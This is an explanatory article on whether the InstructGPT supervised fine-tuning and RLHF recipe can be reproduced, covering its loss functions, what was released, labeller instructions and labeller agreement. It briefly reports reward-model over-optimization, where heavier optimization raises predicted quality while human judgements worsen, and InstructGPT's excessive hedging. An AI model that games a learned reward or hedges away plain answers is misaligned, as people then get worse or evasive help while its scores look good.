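# Reproducibility of the supervised fine-tuning and RLHF recipe for instruction-following models

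## What is the recipe, and what would count as reproducing it?

Developers first train a large language model on web pages and other writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a three-stage recipe for training a pretrained model to follow instructions. The team, at OpenAI, started from the company's 2020 model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 answered with a list of further story assignments, which is a reasonable guess at what might follow such a sentence on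 a web page.

### The three stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model further on example prompts and answers, still by next-token prediction. Ouyang and colleagues paid about 40 people, called labellers, to write the answers and to compare and rate model outputs. The SFT set held about 13,000 training prompts. The models began to overfit after one pass over the data, judged by prediction error on unseen demonstrations. Anyone copying the procedure would need to know that the team still trained for 16 passes, because human ratings kept improving. They then picked the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, which belongs to the next stage.

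A reward model gives an answer a single score. To train one, labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which the labeller preferred. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number, and training on about 33,000 prompts' worth of rankings minimises a loss. For a single preference pair, the loss is

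$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ is the score of the other one. The reward model computes each score, usually written $r_\theta(x,y)$, from the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the team averaged the loss over all of them.

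Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%, and the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give that choice a 27% chance and a loss of 1.31. Two equal scores give each answer a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.31. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the team shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

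The third stage is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure takes its name from it: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model under training, known at this point as the policy, starts from an SFT model. It receives one of about 31,000 prompts, writes an answer and gets a reward. No person rates these answers, because the reward model stands in for the labellers. The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of answers that earned more than expected while limiting the size of each update. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

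$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ the probability under the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. At that setting, an answer that the policy has come to produce 22,000 times as often as the SFT model did (a log ratio of 10) loses 0.2 points, a fifth of the gap between the two answers in the example above. So the leash is fairly long.

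Some penalty is necessary, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies with penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse even as their predicted quality rose, a problem called over-optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

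InstructGPT also mixes next-token training on pretraining text into PPO, because plain PPO made the models worse at several public benchmarks. This adds a term $\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)]$ to the objective. The resulting version is called PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" without further qualification refers to it. A later test that leaves out the mixing is, strictly, a test of a closely related model. The second and third stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models.

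The recipe takes much less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train and their largest PPO-ptx model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two runs together used less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, though this leaves out the experimental runs and the labellers' time.

### Where the recipe came from

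When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it described RLHF as an existing technique, and the main parts were at least two years old. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 60,000 it learned to summarise, though mostly by copying whole sentences. Stiennon and colleagues moved to pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and started the policy from a supervised model. InstructGPT adopted this form of the method and extended it from summaries to the full range of requests customers typed. At about the same time,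 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a general assistant at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They did no supervised training on demonstrations, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and updated their models roughly every week.

"The recipe" is therefore a family of methods, some only loosely related. Four papers that share several authors differ on whether there is a supervised stage, how many answers a labeller compares at once, and which model the KL penalty is measured against. Anyone who reports that RLHF does or doesn't work has tested one version of it.

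One of InstructGPT's best-known results, that people can prefer a small model trained with human feedback to a much larger one trained without it, also has a precedent in this line of work. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a purely supervised model ten times the size, the figure was 43%.

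### What InstructGPT was supposed to show

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which labellers preferred one model's answer to another's. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these win rates matter today as claims about a training method.

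| Claim | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers prefer 1.3B InstructGPT to 175B GPT-3 | Higher win rate for the smaller model | Both models against the 175B SFT model |
| Labellers prefer 175B InstructGPT to 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | Direct comparison |
| The preference survives a better prompt for GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% | Direct comparison with "few-shot" GPT-3 |
| InstructGPT makes up less | 21% against 41% | Labellers' checks on tasks where the answer should add nothing to the input |
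| InstructGPT is more truthful | Truthful and informative answers more often | TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods |
| InstructGPT is less toxic, though no less biased | About 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asks for respect | RealToxicityPrompts; two bias datasets |
| The result is not peculiar to the training labellers | Preference for InstructGPT at about the same rate | Labellers who produced no training data |
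| Benchmark losses are small | Mixing in web text removes most of them | Public datasets; InstructGPT still trails GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation |
| Human feedback beats training on public task collections | 78 ± 4% over FLAN, 79 ± 4% over T0 | Direct comparison with GPT-3 fine-tuned on each collection |

Some of these results have weaker support than a table suggests. The evidence shown for the headline claim about the 1.3B model is a chart comparing each model with the 175B SFT model. That is a sound way to rank many models at once, but it supports the claim only indirectly, and the paper gives no head-to-head percentage to match the 85% for the large model.

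The 71% depends on the quality of the few-shot prompt, a prefix designed to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. According to a footnote by Ouyang and colleagues, two of the authors held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the one with the highest reward model score won. A more thorough search might have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

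The truthfulness claim changed between versions. In the longer first version, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often", and they thanked two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that its automatic metrics overstated the gains. Both versions describe the improvement under human evaluation as small but significant, except that the 1.3B model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. A replication should aim to reproduce the later claim.

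People had typed most of the prompts into earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying models out. Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that users had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This check leaves little doubt about the general direction of the result. The 85% figure is still specific to one group of customers, over 96% of whose prompts were in English, and to about 40 labellers working under particular rules.

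### What the error bars cover

Ouyang and colleagues state that their error bars are 95% confidence intervals, but they don't say which sources of variation the intervals include. The reported intervals, ±3 points at a win rate of 85% and ±4 points at 71%, are about what simple sampling error would produce with 500 independent comparisons. So they seem to reflect the uncertainty from judging a finite set of answers from one finished model against another, which is how much the 85% might move if the team repeated the comparison with new prompts.

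The reported results probably don't show how much the measured effect would change if the team trained the model again. Reinforcement learning depends on random choices, such as the order of prompts and the sampling of answers, so two runs with identical settings can produce different models. Ouyang and colleagues mention repeated runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices) only in side experiments. They used three seeds to test whether reward models generalise to new labellers, and three for a longer run of the 1.3B model. They describe no repeats for the 175B policy behind the headline figures, which is understandable given the cost, so the estimated size of the effect comes from one training run per model.

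Their predecessors worried more about this. Ziegler and colleagues left the error bars off one of their main charts because they had no estimate of the randomness across training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. In their results, a summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they suspected was due to noise. Stiennon and colleagues did print error bars, but these show one standard error, so readers need to roughly double them to compare them with InstructGPT's.

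A preference of 85% is so lopsided, and recurs across enough model sizes, that chance variation in one run is unlikely to explain it. Chance could more plausibly explain the smaller differences, such as those between PPO and PPO-ptx.

### Reproduction, replication and dispute

A reproduction tries to obtain a published result again using the original data, code or closely matched settings. A replication tests the published claim again with different models, data, labellers or judges. When a reproduction fails, the likely causes are an error, an unreported detail or a lucky original run. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the claim may be true for GPT-3 and OpenAI's labellers but false for another model and other labellers. A successful replication is stronger evidence than a successful reproduction that the method works in general, but weaker evidence for the exact figure,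 because there is no reason to expect 85% again from a different model.

A result can be disputed even if no attempt to reproduce it has failed. Critics may accept that the labellers preferred one set of answers but argue that the preference reflects length or a confident tone. Even a perfect reproduction would not settle that dispute. Some claims have never been tested, and because the paper is so widely cited, it is easy to mistake the lack of testing for acceptance.

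Which of these is possible depends first on what the original team released. The most useful comparison is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a later attempt to reproduce the Reddit summarisation work in the open.

| Team | Code | Human data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Training code, for a 124M-parameter model and the simpler mode of data collection only | Some of the labels | Fine-tuned 124M models |
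| Stiennon and colleagues | Code to run the models | 64,832 comparisons, plus evaluation ratings | 1.3B models |
| Ouyang and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Bai and colleagues | None announced | Helpfulness comparisons, with harmlessness data promised for later | None announced |
| Huang and colleagues | Complete training code | Reused the data from Stiennon and colleagues | Trained checkpoints |

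Even the most complete releases in the table have gaps. Ziegler and colleagues released labels from runs of the 774M model, but their public code works only with the small one. OpenAI's archived repository for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* has code to run the supervised baseline, the reward model and the final policy, but the release omits the 6.7B models that produced the strongest summarisation results.

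OpenAI published a repository for InstructGPT that lists a model card, samples of the models' output on public benchmarks, and the labelling instructions for customer prompts. These help with examining the models' answers or imitating the final evaluation, but not with training a model.

In the checklist that NeurIPS requires with each paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" on whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main experimental results. They also answered "No" on whether they had released new assets and on whether they had included the full text of the instructions to participants, explaining that they gave excerpts because the full instructions were very long. They answered "Yes" on whether they had specified all the training details, and the paper does include a long list of settings. They also answered "Yes" on error bars. The checklist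 gives repeated runs with different random seeds as an example of what error bars might reflect, so a quick reader could easily read more into that answer than the paper supports.

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce InstructGPT in the strict sense. OpenAI did not release the customers' prompts, the demonstrations, the rankings or the reward model, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through its paid service. Outsiders can replicate InstructGPT's claims with other models and other people, or reproduce the earlier work it built on.

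Huang and colleagues took the second route. They argued that InstructGPT's pipeline had proved hard to copy because small implementation details can upset the training, answers to open-ended instructions are difficult to evaluate, and each run takes a long time. Summaries are short and easier to judge. Using the original demonstrations and comparisons, and mostly the original settings, they trained Pythia models, an openly available family, at three sizes with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5, another OpenAI language model, judged the results in place of human labellers. Quality rose with model size, as Stiennon and colleagues had reported, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B checkpoint. The work therefore counts as a reproduction in its data and method, and as a replication in its pretrained model and judge. Most serious attempts mix the two in a similar way.

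Huang and colleagues also used the released code to check the formula that Stiennon and colleagues printed for the random starting values of the reward model's last layer. The two did not match, so Huang and colleagues called the difference a minor typo and followed the code. If InstructGPT's long list of settings contains a similar error, outsiders have no released code to check it against.

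## What were the labellers told?

Anyone who repeats the InstructGPT comparison with new labellers has to tell them what counts as a better answer. These instructions affect both training and evaluation, because labellers' choices are used to train the reward model and to calculate the win rates. OpenAI gave its labellers different priorities for the two tasks, and the instructions it published are the ones for evaluation.

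### Choosing the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Customers' prompts were sometimes abusive, sexual or political, which had hardly come up in the earlier work on summaries, so the team screened candidates for how they handled such material. It looked for people who met four criteria:

- They flagged the same prompts and answers as sensitive as the researchers did. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings.
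- They ranked answers to customers' prompts much as the researchers did.
- They wrote good answers to a small set of delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They could name topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement for flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The question about cultural groups had no cutoff. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used candidates' own answers to this question to choose a team that covered a broad range of topics. All the cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective, so another lab could follow this description closely and still end up with a rather different group.

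Labellers scored higher on the flagging and ranking tests when they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. To that extent, the "human preferences" in the data are the researchers' own, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The held-out labellers, who produced no training data, came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They showed a similar preference for InstructGPT, which suggests that the screening didn't create the result. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the instructions, because the team describes no separate instructions for the held-out labellers.

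Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). All 19 agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 of them strongly agreed.

### Writing, rating and ranking

The labellers wrote prompts as well as answers. Early in the project, customers seldom typed instructions into GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to invent some. Labellers made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on uses that people had described when applying for access. They wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT training prompts, or 89%.

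The usual figure of 13,000 demonstrations overstates how much independent human writing a replication would need to match. Many were not written separately, because the researchers built several training prompts from one instruction by sampling different sets of its worked examples. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the labellers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

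A labeller first rated each answer on its own, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and filling in a set of yes-or-no fields. The form had 11 of these fields by the time the team published it, covering, for example, whether the answer attempted the wrong task, made something up, ignored an explicit constraint, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The labeller then ranked all the answers to that prompt. The team encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped tied pairs when training the reward model. A replication that doesn't allow ties would train on close comparisons that OpenAI dropped.

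The labelling form changed during the project. At first, labellers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this took too much speculation about how customers would use the text. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They also rewrote confusing or inconsistent instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They kept the group of labellers small partly to make this frequent contact possible. Since only one labeller judged most comparisons, a label could depend on which version of the instructions was in force and on what someone had just explained in the chat.

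### Helpfulness first, then truth and harmlessness

While labelling training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers say they didn't put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left decisions about refusals to later work.

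The evaluation instructions give labellers a fairly precise rule for trading off helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. For most tasks, they should rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. The more helpful answer ranks higher only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers should rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

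Bai and colleagues show how much the order matters with two answers to a request about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. One answer gives a paragraph of practical tips on hiding goods and avoiding attention. The other, from Anthropic's model, apologises and declines.

| | Labelling for training | Labelling for the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Helpfulness to the user | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
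| Preferred answer | The tips | The refusal |
| Reason | They do what the user asked | The tips are much more helpful, but also much more harmful, so the exception does not apply |

Suppose the reward model scores the tips 2.0 and the refusal 1.0. A training step with the training label would widen the gap slightly. With the evaluation label, the step would narrow the gap, and the gradient would be about 2.7 times as large. Enough pairs with the evaluation label would make the reward model favour refusals, and PPO would then train the policy to refuse.

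Real labellers wouldn't have applied either order so mechanically. Ouyang and colleagues told them to use their best judgement, and to consider false or harmful content even when labelling for training. Still, the finished models behave as the training order would suggest. Their developers say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

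The conflict also shows up in questions of fact. The evaluation instructions use the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" as an example. A good answer refutes the premise, and a bad one replies that the matter is not totally clear. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories. Its evaluators had instructions to mark down answers very much like this. The researchers attribute the reply to the small number of training prompts with false premises, so the order of priorities may not be the cause.

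The mismatch probably has little effect on the headline win rates. Labellers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, so direct conflicts between helping and avoiding harm were probably uncommon. Conflicts between helpfulness and accuracy could be more frequent, but nobody has published a count. The mismatch should also have made the test harder for InstructGPT, which was trained on one order of priorities and judged on the other. It gives little reason to doubt that labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

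A team that collects training comparisons using the public labelling instructions will be training on OpenAI's evaluation criteria, and will probably get a more cautious assistant than InstructGPT. To follow the original recipe, the team would have to write its own instructions that put helpfulness first, based on a short description of the ones used in training.

The only set of instructions that Ouyang and colleagues print in full, for rating toxicity, is inconsistent about the scale for rating how naturally an answer continues a piece of text. The introduction gives a scale from 0 to 2, the definitions that follow describe scores of 1, 4 and 7, and a later example again treats 2 as a good score. Labellers could presumably ask which scale to use.

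### How other projects defined a better answer

OpenAI had already learned that brief instructions can go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues described a good summary to their labellers in broad terms, such as "makes sense on its own". On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeller picked the same summary only 38% of the time, when random choice among four would give 25%. Later projects handled this problem quite differently. The table includes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), and Meta's chat model from *Llama 2* (2023).

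| Project | Who labelled | Scale | What made an answer better | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries (2020) | Freelancers and workers from two labelling services, trained on the researchers' choices | 9 points of confidence that one summary beats the other | Six qualities in rough order of weight | Excerpt of the comparison instructions; scoring rubrics |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, most of them screened | Ranking with ties, plus 1–7 for quality | Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation | Evaluation instructions |
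| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers, the regular ones chosen mainly for their writing | Choice of two, with strength of preference | The worker's own sense of "helpful and honest", or of "harmful" | Basic instructions; excerpts of a longer version |
| Sparrow | Native English speakers in the UK with a degree | Best of several answers; separate verdicts on rule-breaking | The rater's overall preference, plus 23 rules | All the rules; images of the tasks |
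| Llama 2-Chat | Annotators who had passed four tests | Choice of two, with four degrees of preference | Helpfulness or safety, under separate guidelines | Description of the guidelines |

Stiennon and colleagues put the most work into making labellers judge as the researchers did. They compared summaries themselves, hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a Reddit post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which revealed ambiguities they would have missed after reading the post. The team also held office hours and video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

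The written definition lists six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on those near the top. It gives no fixed rule for trading them off. Labellers were meant to learn how to do this "through practice and feedback on our website", which someone with only the printed text doesn't have.

One of their examples, picked to show the difficulty, concerns a post by an anxious bride-to-be. Four labellers chose a summary that covered most of her worries but overstated one. Three chose a summary that was entirely accurate but missed the general point. Essence ranks above accuracy in the list, which favours the majority's choice, but the vote was still close.

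Stiennon and colleagues also worried that labellers' standards might drift over the months. To check, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the Reddit users' summaries in most batches. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. Ouyang and colleagues, whose written instructions did change, describe no such check.

Bai and colleagues, by contrast, largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They identified the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not test whether these workers chose the right answers.

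A longer page of instructions was more specific. It asked workers to reward the kind of help a friend or an expert would give, to prefer polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests, and to distrust all web links, because the model often invented them. Workers nevertheless often preferred answers with links that didn't work, so even the full instructions wouldn't fully describe the labels.

For harmlessness, the same team asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the *more* harmful of two answers. In the grocery store example, the worker would choose the answer with the tips, and training would then penalise that answer. The chosen answer also became part of the conversation, so these dialogues moved steadily towards harm. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others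 to have workers choose the better answer.

Sparrow's developers asked raters about preference and rule-breaking in separate tasks. In one task, raters picked the answer they liked best. In another, each rater saw a single short rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether it had. Raters first worked through 5 to 10 practice tasks with explained answers, and for the preference and rule-rating tasks the developers used data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Raters never had to decide whether a useful answer outweighed a broken rule, because the developers later calculated the reinforcement learning reward by putting the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and adding them. This makes the trade-off much easier to copy than OpenAI's, since it doesn't depend on how a labeller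 interprets the words "slightly less harmless".

According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, many of the people who gave preferences had never done the rule tasks and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

Meta also gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* gives the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which might count as helpful but are unsafe under its guidelines. Annotators could judge one quality at a time, and the developers had to balance the two afterwards.

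### Do the instructions change the result?

Labelling instructions probably affect how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedges too much. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. They suspected that this was partly because labellers, who were told to reward "epistemic humility" (honesty about uncertainty), favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned this preference. Anthropic's trouble with the "more harmful" choice also suggests that instructions matter. But both teams were explaining results after the fact, and neither trained a second model under different instructions to check.

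The Sparrow project varied its instructions in one experiment. The developers collected 1,078 dialogues with a baseline model. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the model break one specific rule, and in the other 540 they tried to make it say anything "that could be considered harmful". Other raters then checked the dialogues against all the rules, with two people for each rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* concludes that specific instructions let developers target and improve particular failures. However, raters agreed moderately well on the general harm rule and less well on some subtle specific rules, such as the ban on microaggressions.

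This is useful evidence on how to look for harmful answers, but it does not test the change of priorities in InstructGPT, because the experiment varied what participants looked for and not the order in which they ranked helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The contrast between the groups was also fairly mild, since participants with the general instruction could see the specific harm rules too.

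None of the projects in the table reports giving two groups of labellers the same answers under opposite orders of priority. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on labels, and through them on models, needed more study. A team could measure the effect on labels with only a few hundred prompts, each with two answers, by assigning labellers at random to the two orders and counting how many labels flip. Measuring the effect on models would also require training two reward models and two policies.

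### What developers disclose now

The newest survey of what developers disclose suggests that outsiders know less about recent models' labellers than about InstructGPT's. The survey, *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), uses ten questions to examine the public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions include who chose the objectives, how developers rank conflicting objectives, how they hire and prepare annotators, and whether they publish the data.

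Developers were mostly open about the form of the task, such as whether annotators compared two answers or edited one. They gave limited detail on how they selected and trained annotators, and they rarely specified what annotators should do when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict. Chalkidis also criticises recent work for not disclosing how human feedback was collected, which hides the labour involved. The survey is one researcher's reading of public documents, and a developer may have detailed rules that it keeps private, but those wouldn't help anyone trying to replicate the work.

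By this standard, InstructGPT looks rather good. Its developers disclosed an awkward reversal of priorities and published the trade-off rule for their evaluation. Chalkidis had to rely on their paper as the documentation for GPT-3.5. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis had to rely on the work of Bai and colleagues because no other documentation was available.

The workforce has also grown. Surge AI, a labelling company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had reportedly contracted more than a million people by 2025. A group of 40 labellers can settle hard cases with the researchers in a chat room, but one that large has to rely much more on written guidelines. A lab that keeps its guidelines private therefore withholds more of its method than it would have in 2022.

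Developers are replacing some human labels with text that a model generates from a list of stated objectives, a trend that Chalkidis traces to Anthropic's "Constitutional AI". The prompt then replaces the labelling instructions. A developer could publish that prompt word for word and name the model that received it, which would make this step easier to reproduce than what OpenAI's contractors learned through feedback and conversation.

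## How far do labellers agree with one another?

Only one labeller judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so how reproducible those labels are depends largely on whether a second labeller would have made the same choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which they called quite high for such a complex task. At that rate, a different labeller would have reversed more than a quarter of the choices.

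### Agreement in each project

Other projects measured agreement in different ways. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) report one of the later figures in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their lab re-labelled 160 preference pairs from the dataset that Anthropic released with its 2022 assistant. The last column of the table gives agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

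| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labellers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 summaries (2019) | A researcher with a labeller, choosing the best of four | 38% | 0.17 |
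| Re-labelling of Anthropic's data | Three lab members, who could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad" | No percentage given | 0.46 |

Differences in how studies handle ties could alone produce gaps this large. If half the pairs in a dataset have an obvious winner and labellers can see no difference between the answers in the other half, two labellers who have to choose a winner will match on 75% of the pairs. If they can call a tie, they will match on all of them. InstructGPT's labellers could rank answers as tied, but Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties when calculating agreement. Bai and colleagues kept ties and the weakest preferences out of their dataset, which should have raised agreement, yet theirs is the lowest of the two-answer rates.

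Bai and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart. Their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy when the answers came from the project's first model, 70% when a reward model had already picked the best of several answers, and 67% when the answers came from models trained with RLHF. A team that repeats the recipe with a stronger starting model should therefore expect lower agreement, even if its labellers are just as careful.

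Surprisingly, InstructGPT's unscreened held-out labellers agreed with each other more often than its screened labellers did, by a margin well outside the error bars in the table. Difficulty may also explain this gap. The held-out labellers produced no training data, so they may have seen more pairs in which one answer came from a much weaker model. The figures are no evidence that screening made labellers more consistent.

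The 63% is low partly because it measures agreement between two different groups. OpenAI had selected labellers who ranked answers as its researchers did, while Anthropic had mostly selected people who wrote well. The figure is also based on only about 320 examples, so its margin of error is roughly 5 points. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

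### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

If labellers disagree, even a perfect reward model will fail to predict some of their choices. The agreement rate puts limits on how many.

Suppose that a share $m$ of all possible labellers would choose the more popular answer in a pair. The best a reward model can do is to give that answer the higher score, and it will then match a randomly chosen label with probability $m$. Two independent labels will match with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. It helps to write $d = 2m - 1$, which is 0 if labellers split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. Averaging over all pairs, the agreement rate $a$ and the best possible accuracy $A$ are

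$$a = \frac{1 + E[d^2]}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1 + E[d]}{2}$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $d$ itself, so $A$ is at least $a$. And since the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, $E[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$. Together these give

$$a \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Given InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a labeller's choice is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, and 83.6% if they split 83.6% to 16.4% on every pair. Real data must be a mixture, and we can't tell from a single agreement rate which end is closer. A team would need many labels on each of a few hundred pairs to find out.

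The calculation assumes that labellers choose independently, always pick one of the two answers, and come from the same pool as the people whose labels test the reward model. It also assumes that the agreement rate and the accuracy were measured on similar pairs of answers. Advice in OpenAI's shared chat room may have made the labels match more often than independent ones would, in which case the true ceiling would be somewhat lower. The ceiling applies only to predicting one person's label, so a perfect reward model could still match the majority of a large panel every time.

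InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. This might still have been 11 points below the best achievable accuracy, because a model that has learned the popular choice should predict a labeller's choices better than a second labeller with personal quirks would. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained to predict crowdworkers, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

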